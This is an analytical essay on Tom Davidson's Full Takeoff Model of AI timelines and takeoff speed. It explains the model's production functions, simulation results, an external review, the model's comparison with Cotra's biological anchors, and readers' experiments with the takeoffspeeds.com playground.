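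Cotra began revising her view long before the retrospective. In August 2022 she published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, in which she moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

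## The Full Takeoff Model: a simulated economy in Python

In Cotra's spreadsheets, algorithms and chips improve on a fixed schedule, no matter how capable AI becomes. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model replaces the schedule with a simulated economy, in which AI that can do some tasks speeds up research toward AI that can do the rest. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements with small adjustments, so comparing the two models shows roughly how much the forecast depends on the rest of the model.

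Davidson designed the model and chose its inputs, while Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website, the model combines Cotra's framework with earlier macroeconomic models of automation, such as one by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. Davidson considers his treatment of automation closest to the one in a model Robin Hanson published in 2000.

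### The production function

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of its inputs. Davidson uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that the ease of replacing one input with another stays the same however much of each there is. With capital K and labour L as the inputs, the formula is

Y = T × (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

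Y is output, a is the weight on capital, and T is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers whatever raises output without using more inputs. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, output is a weighted sum, and enough of one input can fully make up for a lack of the other. If ρ is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on the scarcer input, as with left and right shoes. For any negative ρ, K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows, so adding capital alone eventually stops raising output.

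To represent automation, Davidson divides work into many tasks instead of two inputs. Suppose AI takes over a share x of them. The workers move to the remaining tasks, and each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour as before. If AI does only as much on its tasks as people do on theirs, total output also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI can do an unlimited amount, the terms for its tasks vanish from the sum and output rises by

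1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

In the summary Open Philanthropy published, Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The last column below shows the result if ρ is −1.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise, ρ = −0.5 | Largest rise, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 16 times |

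The actual rise depends on how many AIs are running. If AI does half the tasks and gets ten times as much done on each as people do on theirs, output rises to 4.6 times its original level. If it gets a hundred times as much done, output rises to 6.6 times. Extra copies soon add little, and further growth has to come from automating more tasks. The value of ρ matters a lot at high levels of automation, but Davidson calls the empirical evidence for it only weakly relevant.

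Some tasks need machines and equipment rather than people or AIs, so Davidson gives capital a fixed share of the tasks. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GDP about 6 times and the pace of hardware research about 100 times. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the GDP figure at about 4. A small change in the capital weight, a, can produce a gap this large in the two-input formula. With unlimited cognitive labour, only the capital term remains, and output rises by a factor of a^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.5, a capital weight of 0.4 gives 6.25 and a weight of 0.5 gives 4. These weights are illustrative, but nobody can measure the real ones precisely enough to choose between 4 and 6.

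### One time step

The model has three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each function takes capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and TFP. Their outputs determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next time step. Labour and TFP are exogenous, so AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not science in general, an omission that Davidson acknowledges in a footnote. In software research, the computers used for experiments replace capital, so a shortage of them can hold back progress however many AI researchers there are.

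Davidson then uses a semi-endogenous growth model to translate research output into better chips and algorithms. In this model, progress depends on research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. He fits the model to historical data, in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produced about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

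Here is a simplified one-year step using Davidson's growth rates. It starts when the largest training run reaches 10³² effective FLOP, which in his best guess allows AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks. According to the table above, AI then raises research output to between 1.25 and 1.95 times what it would otherwise be, so this example uses 1.6.

With AI, cumulative software research grows at 40% a year instead of 25%. Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.25 times as fast as that research, so it grows at 50% instead of 31%. Cumulative hardware research grows at 8% instead of 5%, and FLOP per dollar grows five times as fast, at 40% instead of 25%. Spending on the largest run grows at 22%, doubling about every three years. The three rates add up to 112%, so effective compute rises by 0.49 OOMs. Without AI, they would add up to 78%, or 0.34 OOMs.

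The next step starts at about 10³²·⁵ FLOP. If the automated share rises evenly with each OOM until it reaches 100% at 10³⁶, AI can now perform about 30% of tasks, and the possible boost to research is between 1.4 and 2.9. The loop speeds up in this way at every step, but the extra research also enlarges the cumulative total, so the same yearly effort adds a smaller percentage later. Davidson notes that the immediate boost is a good guide only if the effective FLOP gap is narrow, because a wide gap leaves time for these diminishing returns to accumulate.

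The program includes several complications that this example omits. New chip designs take time to reach the market, and the stock of chips in use lags behind annual production. Research also has a parallelisation penalty, so ten researchers working for ten years make more progress than a hundred working for one. AI also raises GDP. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest run rises by the same four percentage points.

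Investment has the least theory behind it of any part of the loop. Once AI automates enough tasks for businesses and governments to "wake up", human labour and capital in hardware research grow at 17% a year instead of 4%, and the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. *GATE* also has semi-endogenous research growth, but it imposes adjustment costs on building up compute and other capital. Davidson puts the wake-up threshold at 6% of tasks in his main text and 3% in a footnote, so anyone reproducing his runs has to check the input sheet.

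### Estimating the effective FLOP gap

The example above assumed an effective FLOP gap of 4 OOMs, from 10³² FLOP for 20% of tasks to 10³⁶ for all of them. Davidson considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. The gap has an upper limit because AI can't yet do 20% of tasks. Davidson believes even a run of 10²⁷ effective FLOP would fall short of that threshold, so if AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap must be below 9 OOMs.

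Davidson's other evidence gives conflicting estimates of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs. The estimate from human brains is smaller. Studies associate a 10% larger brain with about 5 extra IQ points, and extrapolating this "heroically", in Davidson's word, gives 120 points for a brain ten times as large. He thinks that would be enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute, which would make the gap 2 OOMs. But if the easy tasks require training on problems that last seconds and the hardest require training on problems that last months, the gap is over 5 OOMs.

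Davidson also considers how hard it is to automate part of a job. If businesses have to reorganise their work before a limited AI is useful, then AI may not reach the 20% threshold until it can do nearly everything, which would narrow the gap. He settles on 4 OOMs by weighing these considerations informally, so one of the most important inputs to a detailed simulation is a judgement made outside the program.

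### From eight years to three

Davidson reports how takeoff time changes as he adds detail to the calculation.

| Version | Approximate takeoff, years |
|---|---|
| Toy model without help from AI | 8 |
| Simulator without help from AI | 12 |
| Simulator with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Monte Carlo median after excluding some combinations of inputs | 4 |
| Monte Carlo median, with research possibly easier to automate | 3 |

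Takeoff lasts eight years in the toy model and five in the finished simulator. The simulator includes bottlenecks in research and chip production that the toy model omits, which lengthen takeoff by four years. Automation then shortens it by seven. Comparing only the two totals would therefore understate how much AI assistance matters.

The next reduction comes from ruling out some combinations of inputs. The Monte Carlo simulation draws 10,000 sets of inputs, but redraws any set that implies AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. For example, a training requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP and a gap of 7 OOMs would put the 20% threshold at 10²³ FLOP, which developers had already passed. The simulation can therefore pair low requirements only with narrow gaps, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

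The last year disappears because Davidson allows for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it may already do most research tasks, so progress is fast from the start of takeoff. If takeoff instead means the time from automating 20% of research tasks to automating 100% of them, the median is 4.3 years, because that period begins earlier.

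A tenth of the simulation runs that reach full automation by 2100 have a takeoff of 0.8 years or less, and a tenth have one of 12.5 years or more. Very fast takeoffs mostly happen when the gap is small and developers still use a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they can cross most of the gap just by using more chips.

The median takeoff length has to be calculated from the individual runs, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. In the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website, the median year for automating 20% of tasks is 2038.3 and the median year for automating all of them is 2043.3. Those dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years. A minority of runs with very long takeoffs pulls the average up to 5.1 years.

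Davidson based his own forecast on the Monte Carlo distribution, adjusting it by eye for things the model leaves out. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under one year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities. He also generally lengthened takeoff by about 30% to account for delays in deploying AI and reallocating workers. His median stays at three years, but his 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20.

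### Why the median moved from 2053 to 2043

According to Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary, the model's median year for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Davidson gives for Cotra's. He attributes the difference to three structural changes:

- AI that falls short of AGI speeds up software and hardware research and raises GDP. This brings the date forward by about six years.
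- Spending on the largest training run keeps growing for longer. In Cotra's model it slows to 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion, whereas Davidson lets it double every three years up to about 1% of world GDP. This is worth about two years.
- Developers can make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think. Including this shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years.

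These effects add up to more than ten years. Davidson also mentions factors that lengthen his timelines, but he doesn't give their sizes. The estimates are best read as separate experiments on the model, because removing one mechanism changes how much the others contribute.

The third change depends on how much computation will be available for running AI. Davidson assumes that an AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. If training takes about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, it occupies computers that perform 10²⁹ FLOP per second. Those computers could then run 10¹³ AGIs, which matches his figure of about 10 trillion, whereas tens of thousands of people work on the most advanced AI software. He argues that developers could use some of this computation earlier. For example, OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best one helped as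 much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks that longer thinking could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, or possibly more.

Davidson describes the two models as using the same distribution of training requirements, but he notes two changes in a footnote. He assumes that AGI requires 1 OOM more than Cotra's transformative AI, and he cuts the probability that even the evolution anchor is too low from 10% to 4%. In Cotra's model, the smaller tail would make the median about two years earlier. The extra OOM would delay it by about four years, because effective compute grows by only about a quarter of an OOM a year once spending has reached its limit. Davidson also forecasts AI that could automate all cognitive work, which is a higher bar than Cotra's AI that transforms the economy. The structural changes may therefore shorten the timeline by somewhat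 more than the ten-year difference suggests.

Davidson also compares the models for three fixed training requirements:

| FLOP for AGI, 2020 algorithms | Gap, OOMs | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Difference, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 |

The last row of Davidson's table gives a difference of 8 years, but the dates are 12 years apart, so either the difference or one of the dates must be wrong. This slightly affects his claim that the shift is very sensitive to the size of the gap, because a 12-year difference would make it look more sensitive than an 8-year one.

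Inputs can still matter as much as the new structure. Davidson reran the Monte Carlo with a more aggressive distribution of training requirements, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The median year for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, a shift close to the difference between Cotra's model and his. He also ranks the training requirement first among the factors that affect takeoff speed, ahead of the gap, the parallelisation penalty and the returns to software research.

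### A spreadsheet of inputs for a Python program

Davidson's model still uses a spreadsheet, but only for the inputs. Epoch AI provides a Google Sheet with a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value for each parameter. A separate tab controls the correlations between groups of parameters, and another sheet sets the training requirement and the gap for a comparison of nine scenarios.

The model's inputs are in a Google Sheet, so an economist who disagrees with one can change it without reading any Python, but the code history doesn't record those changes. The repository has 692 commits and no numbered releases, so an outsider can't tell from its front page which versions of the code and sheet produced the published tables.

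Davidson's footnotes describe the sampling rule that conflicts with the repository's instructions. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the conservative value is 1 and the best guess is 100, no draw is below 1 and one in twenty is below about 1.6. The instructions treat the conservative value as the 5th percentile, so one in twenty draws would be below 1. The training requirement is an exception, because the program draws it from Cotra's distribution.

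Correlations between parameters also affect the extremes. If spending on software research grows quickly, Davidson expects spending on hardware research to do so too. Independent draws would often combine a high value for one with a low value for the other, and the two would partly cancel out, so correlated draws produce more very fast and very slow takeoffs. Davidson thinks he set the correlations too high, which exaggerates the extremes, whereas the limits on each parameter understate them. He doesn't estimate which error is larger.

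Neither Davidson's summary nor the repository's instructions mention an earlier spreadsheet version of the whole model, though one version of his toy model in Google Sheets includes the basic feedback loop. If he had tried to build the full economy in a spreadsheet and given up, that would be good evidence that the tool limited the theory. But the surviving files are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the sheets were teaching aids and Davidson always intended the full model to be a program.

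Epoch AI warns people off the untidy code but points them to a core file. An outside auditor could also write a new version from the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics separately from the program, and compare the results. This would catch errors that rerunning the original code can't, but it would take far more work than checking formulas in a spreadsheet.

### The external review

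The most detailed published criticism, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, comes from an external reviewer who read a draft. The reviewer calls the report close to the best this kind of analysis can achieve, but compares it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. Davidson's responses are visible mainly in what he changed or kept in the published version.

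One objection concerns the multiplication of hardware and software. In the three-factor equation, an algorithm that is twice as efficient doubles effective compute for a run of any size. The reviewer argues that better algorithms may instead help large runs more than small ones, so that software acts as an exponent on hardware. The evidence is a 2021 paper by Droppo and Elibol, which compared two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer. From its results the reviewer calculates how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

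LSTM compute / C₀ = (transformer compute / C₀)^1.18

The two designs perform equally well at C₀, which is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Between a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 10³⁶, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 10^(12 × 0.18), or about 150. Measuring the advantage on the smaller run and treating it as constant would therefore underestimate it on the larger run by a factor of 150. Three such breakthroughs before AGI would raise the error to a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs, which is more than Davidson's whole best-guess gap.

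This would bring AGI considerably closer, but the calculation extrapolates from a comparison of two designs across twelve orders of magnitude and depends on later breakthroughs having a similar effect. Davidson kept the multiplication. A user could approximate the reviewer's view by raising the returns to software research, but that would speed up progress at every scale, whereas the reviewer argues that the benefit grows with scale. To test that view properly, a user would have to edit the equation in the code.

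The reviewer also thinks Davidson misuses his evidence on the effective FLOP gap. AI passed the best human Go players while still useless at many jobs, so the time it takes to cross the human range in one game is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs. Several of Davidson's estimates are also lower bounds. If one line of evidence shows the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows it is at least 5, the gap is at least 5, and averaging the two makes no sense. In the published summary, Davidson says the real gap is probably bigger than the 4 OOMs he infers from language benchmarks, but his overall estimate is still 4. His toy calculation assumes that 1 OOM comes from using a larger fraction of the world's chips and the rest accumulates at 0.4 OOMs a year, so a gap of 5 OOMs would take 10 years to cross, compared with 7.5 years for a gap of 4.

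Davidson thinks a narrower gap can partly represent deployment lags. If businesses need time to adapt to weak AI but little time to adapt to strong AI, the two thresholds end up closer together. The reviewer accepts that this changes takeoff time in the right direction but doubts that it gets the path right. Near AGI, the model can produce software progress that accelerates without limit. This requires the delay between inventing an improvement and using it to shrink towards zero, since a fixed delay of six months would prevent progress from speeding up every few weeks. The published model still has no such delay, which Davidson lists as a limitation. He argues that lags in AI research and chip production will be short because neither involves the public directly. He also added 30% to takeoff time by hand, partly to cover these lags.

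The reviewer seems to have had more success with the trade-off between training and thinking time. It was switched off in the draft, which the reviewer rated a serious problem because the results were so sensitive to it. The published summary lists the trade-off among the reasons for the earlier median. The published range for the trade-off, 1 to 3 OOMs, also resembles the maximum of about 3 in a notebook the reviewer had shared with Davidson. The reviewer also endorsed the ideas that experiments need computing power and that AI research may be much easier to automate than other work, and both are in the published model. Davidson may have been planning these changes anyway, but they show how easy it was to add new mechanisms to the simulator.

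Davidson's sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, but the reviewer wanted to know how much each input matters on average across the other inputs' possible values, and which pairs matter in combination. Davidson's toy calculation illustrates how one input's effect can depend on another. Being able to cross 1 OOM by using a larger fraction of the world's chips cuts takeoff from 10 years to 7.5 (25%) if the gap is 4 OOMs, but from 5 years to 2.5 (50%) if the gap is 2 OOMs. An analysis that holds the gap at 4 OOMs would find only the 25% reduction. The published analysis still holds other inputs fixed, and Epoch AI calls it "superficial".

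The remaining major criticism was that nobody had tested the model against the past. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the following ten years, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably fitted some parameters to that period. The reviewer also suggested identifying surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The published summary reports neither test.

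Later data provide a partial substitute. Crossing 4 OOMs without any further acceleration takes 7.2 years at the growth in effective compute that Davidson expected, about 3.6 times a year, and 3.9 years at the actual rate that Alexander reports, 10.7 times a year. Davidson's starting rate was too slow, and the model's more elaborate feedback could not correct it. The weakest input, taken from Cotra, was the assumption that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency every 2.5 years. Davidson acknowledged that most measurements in specific fields showed a doubling every one to two years, and he warned that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. In the same summary, when he estimates the time from AGI to superintelligence, he says that software is already doubling about once a year.

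The reviewer expected takeoff to be faster and sooner than the model predicts, because a new method could produce a sudden jump. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. But if progress is as smooth as the model assumes, the reviewer expected takeoff to be slower than predicted, because the gap is probably wider than 4 orders of magnitude. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the model should assume a smooth relationship between effective compute and automation, which changing the inputs can't resolve.

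### Two sets of medians

The model's website gives conflicting figures for the main results. The text of the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median AGI year of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson's summary gives 2043 and 2.9 years. The table in the site's *Monte Carlo analysis* matches the summary, so the 2045 and 3.6 figures appear to be left over from a different run, probably an earlier one.

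Chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between the two runs. Judging by how tightly the published results cluster around their medians, random sampling with 10,000 draws should move the median date by only about a quarter of a year and the median takeoff by about a twentieth of a year. The actual differences are nearly two years and 0.7 years. If the other run used anywhere near 10,000 draws, either the inputs or the code must have changed between the two. Epoch AI gives no explanation, and without numbered releases an outsider would have to search the repository's history for the right version of the code, and the matching input sheet may no longer exist.

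The site and the summary also give different base years for the training requirement. Both put the median at about 10³⁶ FLOP, but with 2022 algorithms on the site and 2020 algorithms in the summary. At the rate Davidson assumes, two years of algorithmic progress reduce the requirement by a factor of 1.7, or about a quarter of an OOM. That is far smaller than the uncertainty about the requirement itself, but it would matter to anyone trying to reproduce the published figures exactly.

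## takeoffspeeds.com: what readers could and could not change

Readers who don't write code can test Davidson's model on takeoffspeeds.com, the website Epoch AI built for it. In his launch post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson describes the model as user-friendly and invites readers to play with it. Several readers published their settings and results, which show what they learned from the site and where it misled them.

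### What the site contains

The main page is the playground, which has an input panel, graphs and tables. Scott Alexander, who reviewed Davidson's report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, counts 16 main inputs and 50 additional ones. Users can start from a preset, such as "best guess" or "conservative", and change any value they disagree with.

The site also has a mathematical description built around a diagram. Clicking a part of it, such as investment or the biggest training run, brings up an explanation of how that part works. Epoch AI expected this page to be most useful to people with a background in economics or mathematics. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* itself refers readers who want the conclusions to Davidson's short summary.

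Four further pages hold stored reports, which Epoch AI calculated in advance:

- A Monte Carlo analysis summarises Davidson's 10,000 runs. In 89% of them AI can automate the whole economy before 2100.
- An aggressive Monte Carlo analysis repeats this with lower training requirements.
- A parameter importance analysis shows how much the results depend on each input.
- A timelines analysis compares several scenarios side by side.

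The playground calculates a new result for one set of user-entered inputs at a time. A user who lowers the training requirement gets a new date, but would have to run the Python program to get a new distribution around it.

It is unclear which code the playground runs. Epoch AI's announcement doesn't mention whether the web page has its own version of the equations or sends the inputs to a server, and the repository's instructions cover only the Python program. If there are two versions, one could contain a mistake the other doesn't, and a user who tested the playground would not have tested the program behind the published tables. Entering the same inputs in both and comparing the dates would resolve most of this uncertainty.

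### Kokotajlo's three changes

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote part of Davidson's launch post, published one of the first worked examples in a comment on the model's release. About two years earlier, he had written a story about how the next five years of AI might go. His median estimate of the training requirement in Cotra's framework was then 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of Davidson's. He wanted to know whether entering his old number in the new model would produce a future similar to the one in his story.

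He loaded the best-guess preset and lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. He also made two changes he marked as optional. He raised the returns to software research from 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency per doubling of research to 2.5. In his view, the higher figure fitted the evidence better, and Davidson had halved it. He also narrowed the effective FLOP gap from 4 OOMs to 2, because a lower requirement probably comes with a narrower gap.

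With these settings, AI in the simulation can do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. The singularity, when progress runs away, comes in mid-2028. Kokotajlo found this close enough to his expectations to tentatively adopt it as the background to his story.

The narrower gap matters more than the word "optional" suggests, because the model's code uses both the requirement and the gap to calculate how much effective compute AI needs for smaller shares of tasks. The code calculates u, the seventh root of the gap, and divides the requirement by u⁴ for 50% of tasks, u⁷ for 20%, u^8.5 for 10% and u^9.5 for 5%. Automation begins at the requirement divided by u^10.5. This gives the following thresholds, in FLOP with 2022 algorithms, for tasks in the wider economy.

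| Share of tasks | Best guess | Kokotajlo's requirement, gap still 4 OOMs | Kokotajlo's requirement, gap of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 20% | 10³² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Start of automation | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Alexander puts the largest training runs of 2022 at around 10²⁴ FLOP. If Kokotajlo had changed only the training requirement, the simulation would have started with AI already able to do almost 5% of the economy's tasks, well over the 1% limit in Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation. Kokotajlo avoided the problem because he knew the model well. A reader who changed only the requirement would still get a date, but it would rest on a false assumption about what AI could do in 2022.

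Kokotajlo's example also shows how easily people can use a playground to confirm what they already believe. He recommends trying to make the model match one's intuitions and seeing how hard that is. This is a good way to learn which assumptions an intuition depends on, but because the model has 66 inputs, a match is weak evidence that the intuition is right. In his favour, he had settled on the most important number before the model existed.

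### The update of February 2025

In February 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong used the playground to update the model. The first of its two arguments was that training compute and algorithms had improved much faster than Davidson assumed. According to Epoch AI's data, effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under the playground's original settings. The post describes this as five times faster, which is the ratio of the two yearly multipliers. But how soon developers cross a gap depends on growth in orders of magnitude per year, which was about 2.7 times as fast (1.08 instead of 0.40).

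The second argument was that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. To convert this into a training requirement, the post estimates that the best systems of the time had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson's settings put roughly 2 OOMs between 1% and 20% automation and another 4 between 20% and 100%. If the first 2 OOMs are spread evenly across the doublings from 1% to 20%, a system at 2.5% has covered about 0.6 OOMs and has 5.4 left before full automation. That puts full automation at about 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, and the post enters 2 × 10³².

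Both starting points are uncertain. The 10²⁷ figure is based on the post's guess at the size of OpenAI's o1, inferred from the price OpenAI charged for using it. The 2.5% figure is a judgement informed by METR's tests of AI on research engineering and by interviews with researchers, none of which directly measured a share of tasks.

These are the inputs the post changed in the playground, where "wake-up" is the point at which investment speeds up.

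| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement, FLOP with 2022 algorithms | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³² |
| Yearly growth in the share of chips used for AI training | 55% | 150% |
| The same after wake-up | 110% | 150% |
| Yearly growth in the shares of capital, labour and compute used for hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly growth in the shares of labour and compute used for software research, before and after wake-up | 18% before wake-up | 140% |

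The post's author kept the returns to software research at 1.25, the number Kokotajlo had doubled, because research by Epoch AI supported values in that range. To match Epoch AI's estimate of threefold yearly progress in algorithms, the author instead raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4 times a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The author also kept all of Davidson's equations, the gap, and the curve relating effective compute to automation, despite doubting the curve's shape.

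| Inputs changed | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The growth rates are better supported by data, but changing the requirement alone moves the date further than changing the growth rates alone. A reader who accepts Epoch AI's trends but rejects the 2.5% estimate would therefore get a date of 2034, six years later than the combined result.

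The model caps the share of the world's chips that the largest training run can use at 10%. The post doesn't list this cap as changed, and it may have weakened the first update. At the original growth rate, the simulation reaches the cap in about 2029, seven years after it starts. At 150% a year, it gets there in a little over three years, in about 2025. If the cap was still in place, the rapid growth that motivated the update mostly stopped in the simulation around the time the post came out.

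A rough calculation supports this. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, growth of 12 times a year reaches 10³⁶ in about 11 years, or early 2033, without any help from AI. The playground includes that help but still gives late 2034, so something in the model must have slowed the growth, most likely the cap. The slowdown may be realistic, because developers can't keep raising their share of the world's chips forever. But a user who types in a growth rate could easily assume that it applies throughout the simulation.

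The post's author found the playground poorly suited to fine adjustments and exact readings and built three scenarios in spreadsheets instead, so the headline date of 2030 doesn't come directly from the playground.

- The central scenario keeps the 2.5% estimate, lets growth in computing slow down gradually, and reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028.
- The aggressive scenario assumes that AI can already do 10% of research tasks, narrows the distance from 1% to 100% automation from 6 OOMs to 4.5, and gives 2026.
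- The conservative scenario assumes 1%, widens that distance to 8 OOMs, slows progress sharply, and gives 2035.

The average of the three is about 2030.

The move to spreadsheets removed the model's feedback loops and replaced them with fixed growth rates. The author argues that the loss is small, since in the playground AI contributes little to research until about a year before full automation. The spreadsheets declare full automation once that year arrives. The software didn't require fixed rates, but the author wanted control over individual years, which the playground didn't offer, and hardcoding the rates was the quickest way to get it.

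Kokotajlo's settings and the update's settings produce a singularity and full automation within months of each other in 2028, even though their training requirements differ by a factor of almost 700. Kokotajlo's settings combine a low requirement with Davidson's slower growth in spending, while the update's settings combine a higher requirement with faster growth, so their agreement on 2028 is not independent support for that year.

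Commenters on LessWrong did little to check the post. One praised it and was puzzled that it had drawn so little discussion, but had not examined the logic deeply. Two others said they had never seen it. Another asked for the input file, which anyone would need to repeat the run, and the author shared a link. In the most substantive exchange, a reader suggested that the post had underestimated the cost of data centres. The author agreed, adding that Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4.5 at $400 million, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024. A single training run may therefore take only about 5% of a company's computing budget, so the cost of the run understates what the company must spend.

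### Inputs that do more than their labels suggest

A user can notice a strange result in the playground without being able to explain it. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found one by supposing that the hardest tasks were harder than Davidson thought, while the easier ones stayed the same. To represent this, the critic raised the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widened the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 7, which left the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP. Wake-up then came about two and a half years earlier, although it should not have moved, since it happens when AI can do 6% of tasks.

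In the code, all the thresholds depend on the seventh root of the gap, so widening the gap spreads out the tasks below 20% as well as those above it. In this example, the 6% threshold falls by a factor of about ten. A user who widens the gap to make the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest tasks easier, but can't tell this from the names of the two inputs.

The critic then edited the code so that the thresholds below 20% no longer depended on the gap. With the same inputs, wake-up stayed where it was and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. The edit also mattered in the opposite case, where the gap almost disappears, as it would if AI needed 10³² FLOP to do 20% of tasks and one clever trick then delivered the rest. Davidson's version moves every threshold close to 10³², including the one for wake-up. Compared with the best guess, wake-up then comes three years later and full automation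 a little over a year earlier. In the edited version, wake-up doesn't move and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier.

Davidson has a reasonable defence of his curve. If tasks bunch together above 20%, one might expect them to bunch together below it too. The critic objects that the original curve contains an assumption users can't see or switch off, but doesn't claim that the edited curve is more accurate. The choice of curve can shift the date by two years, so it should be an input.

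Alexander ran into similar trouble when he tried to find settings that prevent an intelligence explosion, which appears in the graphs as a sudden steep rise in software and hardware efficiency. One way was to set the "R&D parallelization penalty" close to zero. His result makes more sense if the number is an exponent on research effort, so that a lower value means a larger penalty, although the name suggests the opposite. A hundred times as many researchers would then count as 25 times as many at a value of 0.7, and as only 1.6 times as many at 0.1.

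It is harder to explain why his other method, setting "labor substitution R&D" close to zero, made the explosion disappear. Alexander thinks this input is ρ from Davidson's production function and that a value near zero means severe bottlenecks, but those come from values far below zero. Unlimited AI that does half of all tasks can raise output at most 8 times if ρ is −0.5 and 2,048 times if ρ is −0.1, so moving ρ towards zero should make the explosion stronger. Perhaps the playground's input is not quite ρ, or the calculation fails near zero because the formula divides by ρ, but a user would have to read the code to find out.

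The conservative preset also removed the explosion, even after Alexander restored both of those inputs to their normal values, and he couldn't tell which of the others was responsible. One systematic way to find out is to restore half of the remaining inputs, see whether the explosion returns, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. This takes six or seven runs if a single input is the cause. It fails if the cause is a combination, and 66 inputs make 2,145 possible pairs. Testing every pair takes a short loop in Python but would take days of typing in a web form.

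### The playground as an audit tool

The playground was better than parts of the written report for learning how the model behaves. The external reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* was fairly confused by the abstract and short summary until they had used the playground and read the long summary. They wanted Davidson to link to the playground early and prominently, and to present the model itself as the main product of his research. The reviewer also credited the long summary, so the playground alone might not have been enough. Alexander also preferred the playground to the written analysis of which inputs matter. In one sitting, he found that the date of AGI moves easily, but that some kind of explosion still occurs after most changes.

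Changing inputs can also disprove a general claim. One of Davidson's main takeaways is that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI if the difficulty of AGI stays the same. The forum critic found a counterexample in the standard playground by widening the gap to 7 OOMs, lowering the substitution input for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and switching off the trade-off between training and thinking time. Takeoff was slower and AGI came later, with the same training requirement. The critic argues that the three changes could easily occur together in reality, because obstacles that make AI hard to integrate into workplaces might cause all of them. Davidson's takeaway holds when a user changes only the gap, which a panel of separate inputs encourages.

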